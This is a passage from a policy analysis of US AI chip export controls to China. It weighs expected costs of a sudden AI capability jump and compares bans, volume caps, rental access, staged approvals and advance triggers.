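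The break-even calculation can show how very large, unlikely losses come to dominate the expected cost. In it, a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss contributes $10 billion. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a fifth as likely, the next contributions are $20 billion and $40 billion. The total grows without limit, so the answer depends entirely on where one stops counting. If each tenfold increase instead makes the loss a twentieth as likely, the contributions are $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds $20 billion. No data on AI could distinguish these two cases. Weitzman's version also relies on risk aversion, because people who have already lost nearly everything suffer more from losing another dollar.

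Discounting matters less for chips than for the climate. Even at a discount rate of 5% a year, a $10 trillion loss three years from now counts as $8.6 trillion today. The commercial gains are more certain than that loss, but the fact that they come sooner adds little to their relative value.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus agrees with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution is important but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports an example from his critique, in which the theorem implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That would make sense only if the strike would cost at least 10^24 dollars, roughly eight billion years of the world's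 present output. People don't spend this much to avoid such small risks.

The same move can rescue any argument for refusing to sell. With all three chances at their low values, a sale raises the chance of the loss by four in a million, an expected cost of $40 million. An opponent who raises the possible loss from $10 trillion to $10,000 trillion raises the expected cost to $40 billion, four times the benefit, without any new evidence about AI or chips. A supporter of sales can do the same with the four-in-a-million chance that a refusal leads to nuclear war, and the precautionary principle then forbids both selling and refusing.

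But the fear of a jump shouldn't be dismissed as a tiny probability of this kind. The starting value of one in a thousand is the product of three ordinary chances, 10%, 5% and 20%, which evidence could change. Another year of large training runs would help in estimating the first, and better figures on who owns which chips would help with the second. A fair rule would let both sides count only losses of a stated size, and only chances that someone can support with reasons beyond the fact that they are possible.

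By that rule, the case for precaution is stronger for cheap restrictions than for a total ban. A restriction that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points. A ban that gave up the full $10 billion would have to cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

### Choices between a ban and free sale

Governments can restrict chip sales in ways that keep some of the revenue. Most of these restrictions work well if the first signs of danger appear months ahead, so the harder test is whether they still help if AI capability jumps without warning.

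| Policy | With months of warning | With no warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ban | Helps | Helps, except with smuggled, rented and Chinese chips |
| Volume cap for each buyer | Helps | Helps if the cap is low enough |
| Older chips only | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Rented access | Helps a lot | Helps only after the jump |
| Staged approvals | Helps | Helps to the extent that chips have not yet shipped |
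| Advance triggers | Helps a lot | Stops later shipments only |

A volume cap doesn't depend on advance warning of a jump because it applies before one happens. The January rule's cap is poorly suited to this danger because it doesn't limit how many chips any one buyer can get. It is tied to the number of H200s American customers have received, so it will stop rising once those customers have moved on to newer chips, but AMD's MI325X has a separate allowance. A cap of 30,000 H200s for each of the ten approved Chinese firms would limit a 100-day training run on any one firm's new chips to about 10^26 FLOP, while still allowing $7.5 billion of sales at $25,000 a chip. Firms could get around it by pooling their chips or adding them to those they already own, and nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP is below the level that would cause a jump.

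Selling only older chips limits the quality of the buyer's hardware, but the buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity and space. Without a volume cap, the restriction is therefore weak protection against a jump, though it does help the seller's own laboratories stay ahead. The January rule also closes a gap by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it took effect, which stops Nvidia from designing a new chip just under the limit. CSIS reports that Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow the links between chips, something the officials who wrote the 2022 controls had not known was possible.

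Only renting lets the seller take compute back, because the chips stay in a data centre outside China, whose owner can end a customer's access within minutes. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies now have to identify the end users. If a jump came without warning, cutting off access would come too late to stop the training run, and the customer might already have copied the finished model. It would still prevent the customer from using those chips to run thousands of copies of the model or to train its successor. However, a large rental gives a customer more compute overnight than any shipment could, so rentals need a limit on how much one customer can use at once.

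US policy currently favours the less reversible choice. Under the January rule, officials judge an H200 sale to a data centre in China on its merits, but presume they will refuse one to the same Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. One reason is the fear that chips in Malaysia will be smuggled into China, but a direct sale to China puts them there anyway. If an American or allied company owned and ran the Malaysian data centre, Washington would keep far more control over the chips than it does after a sale.

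Staged approvals release the chips in parts, with a review before each. Suppose the bureau had divided the 880,000 approved chips into four equal shipments at six-month intervals. If a jump came at a random moment in those two years, buyers would have 550,000 chips on average, about 62% of the total. Staging therefore gives modest protection if there is no warning, and the good behaviour of earlier buyers would be no evidence that the next shipment was safe. Reviews are more useful for catching resale and military use. They would not need a new system, since the bureau expected its January rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, and it could pause at each one.

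In practice, the review of H200 sales was slow and largely secret. Nvidia told ABC News that it took more than half a year. The public learned how many chips were approved only when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the number, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outsiders can't judge whether each stage justified the next if they don't know what the stages were.

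An advance trigger is an event that the government names beforehand as grounds for halting sales immediately. It could be an American laboratory's discovery that a model within the buyers' reach can break into power grids unaided, or proof that a buyer has gathered more chips than its licence allows. The main benefit is a faster response. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration knew by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 were defeating its controls, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. A trigger could have avoided most of that ten-month delay. It cannot recover chips that have already shipped, so if a jump comes without warning, it helps mainly when buyers rent chips, because their access can be cut off.

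A trigger is hard to choose because published signs of progress, such as OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, come late and are hard to interpret. A trigger based on such data would need confidential reports from laboratories and would sometimes halt sales unnecessarily. If sales were $10 billion a year, a month-long false alarm would hold up about $800 million of them, most of which Nvidia could make later if buyers were still interested.
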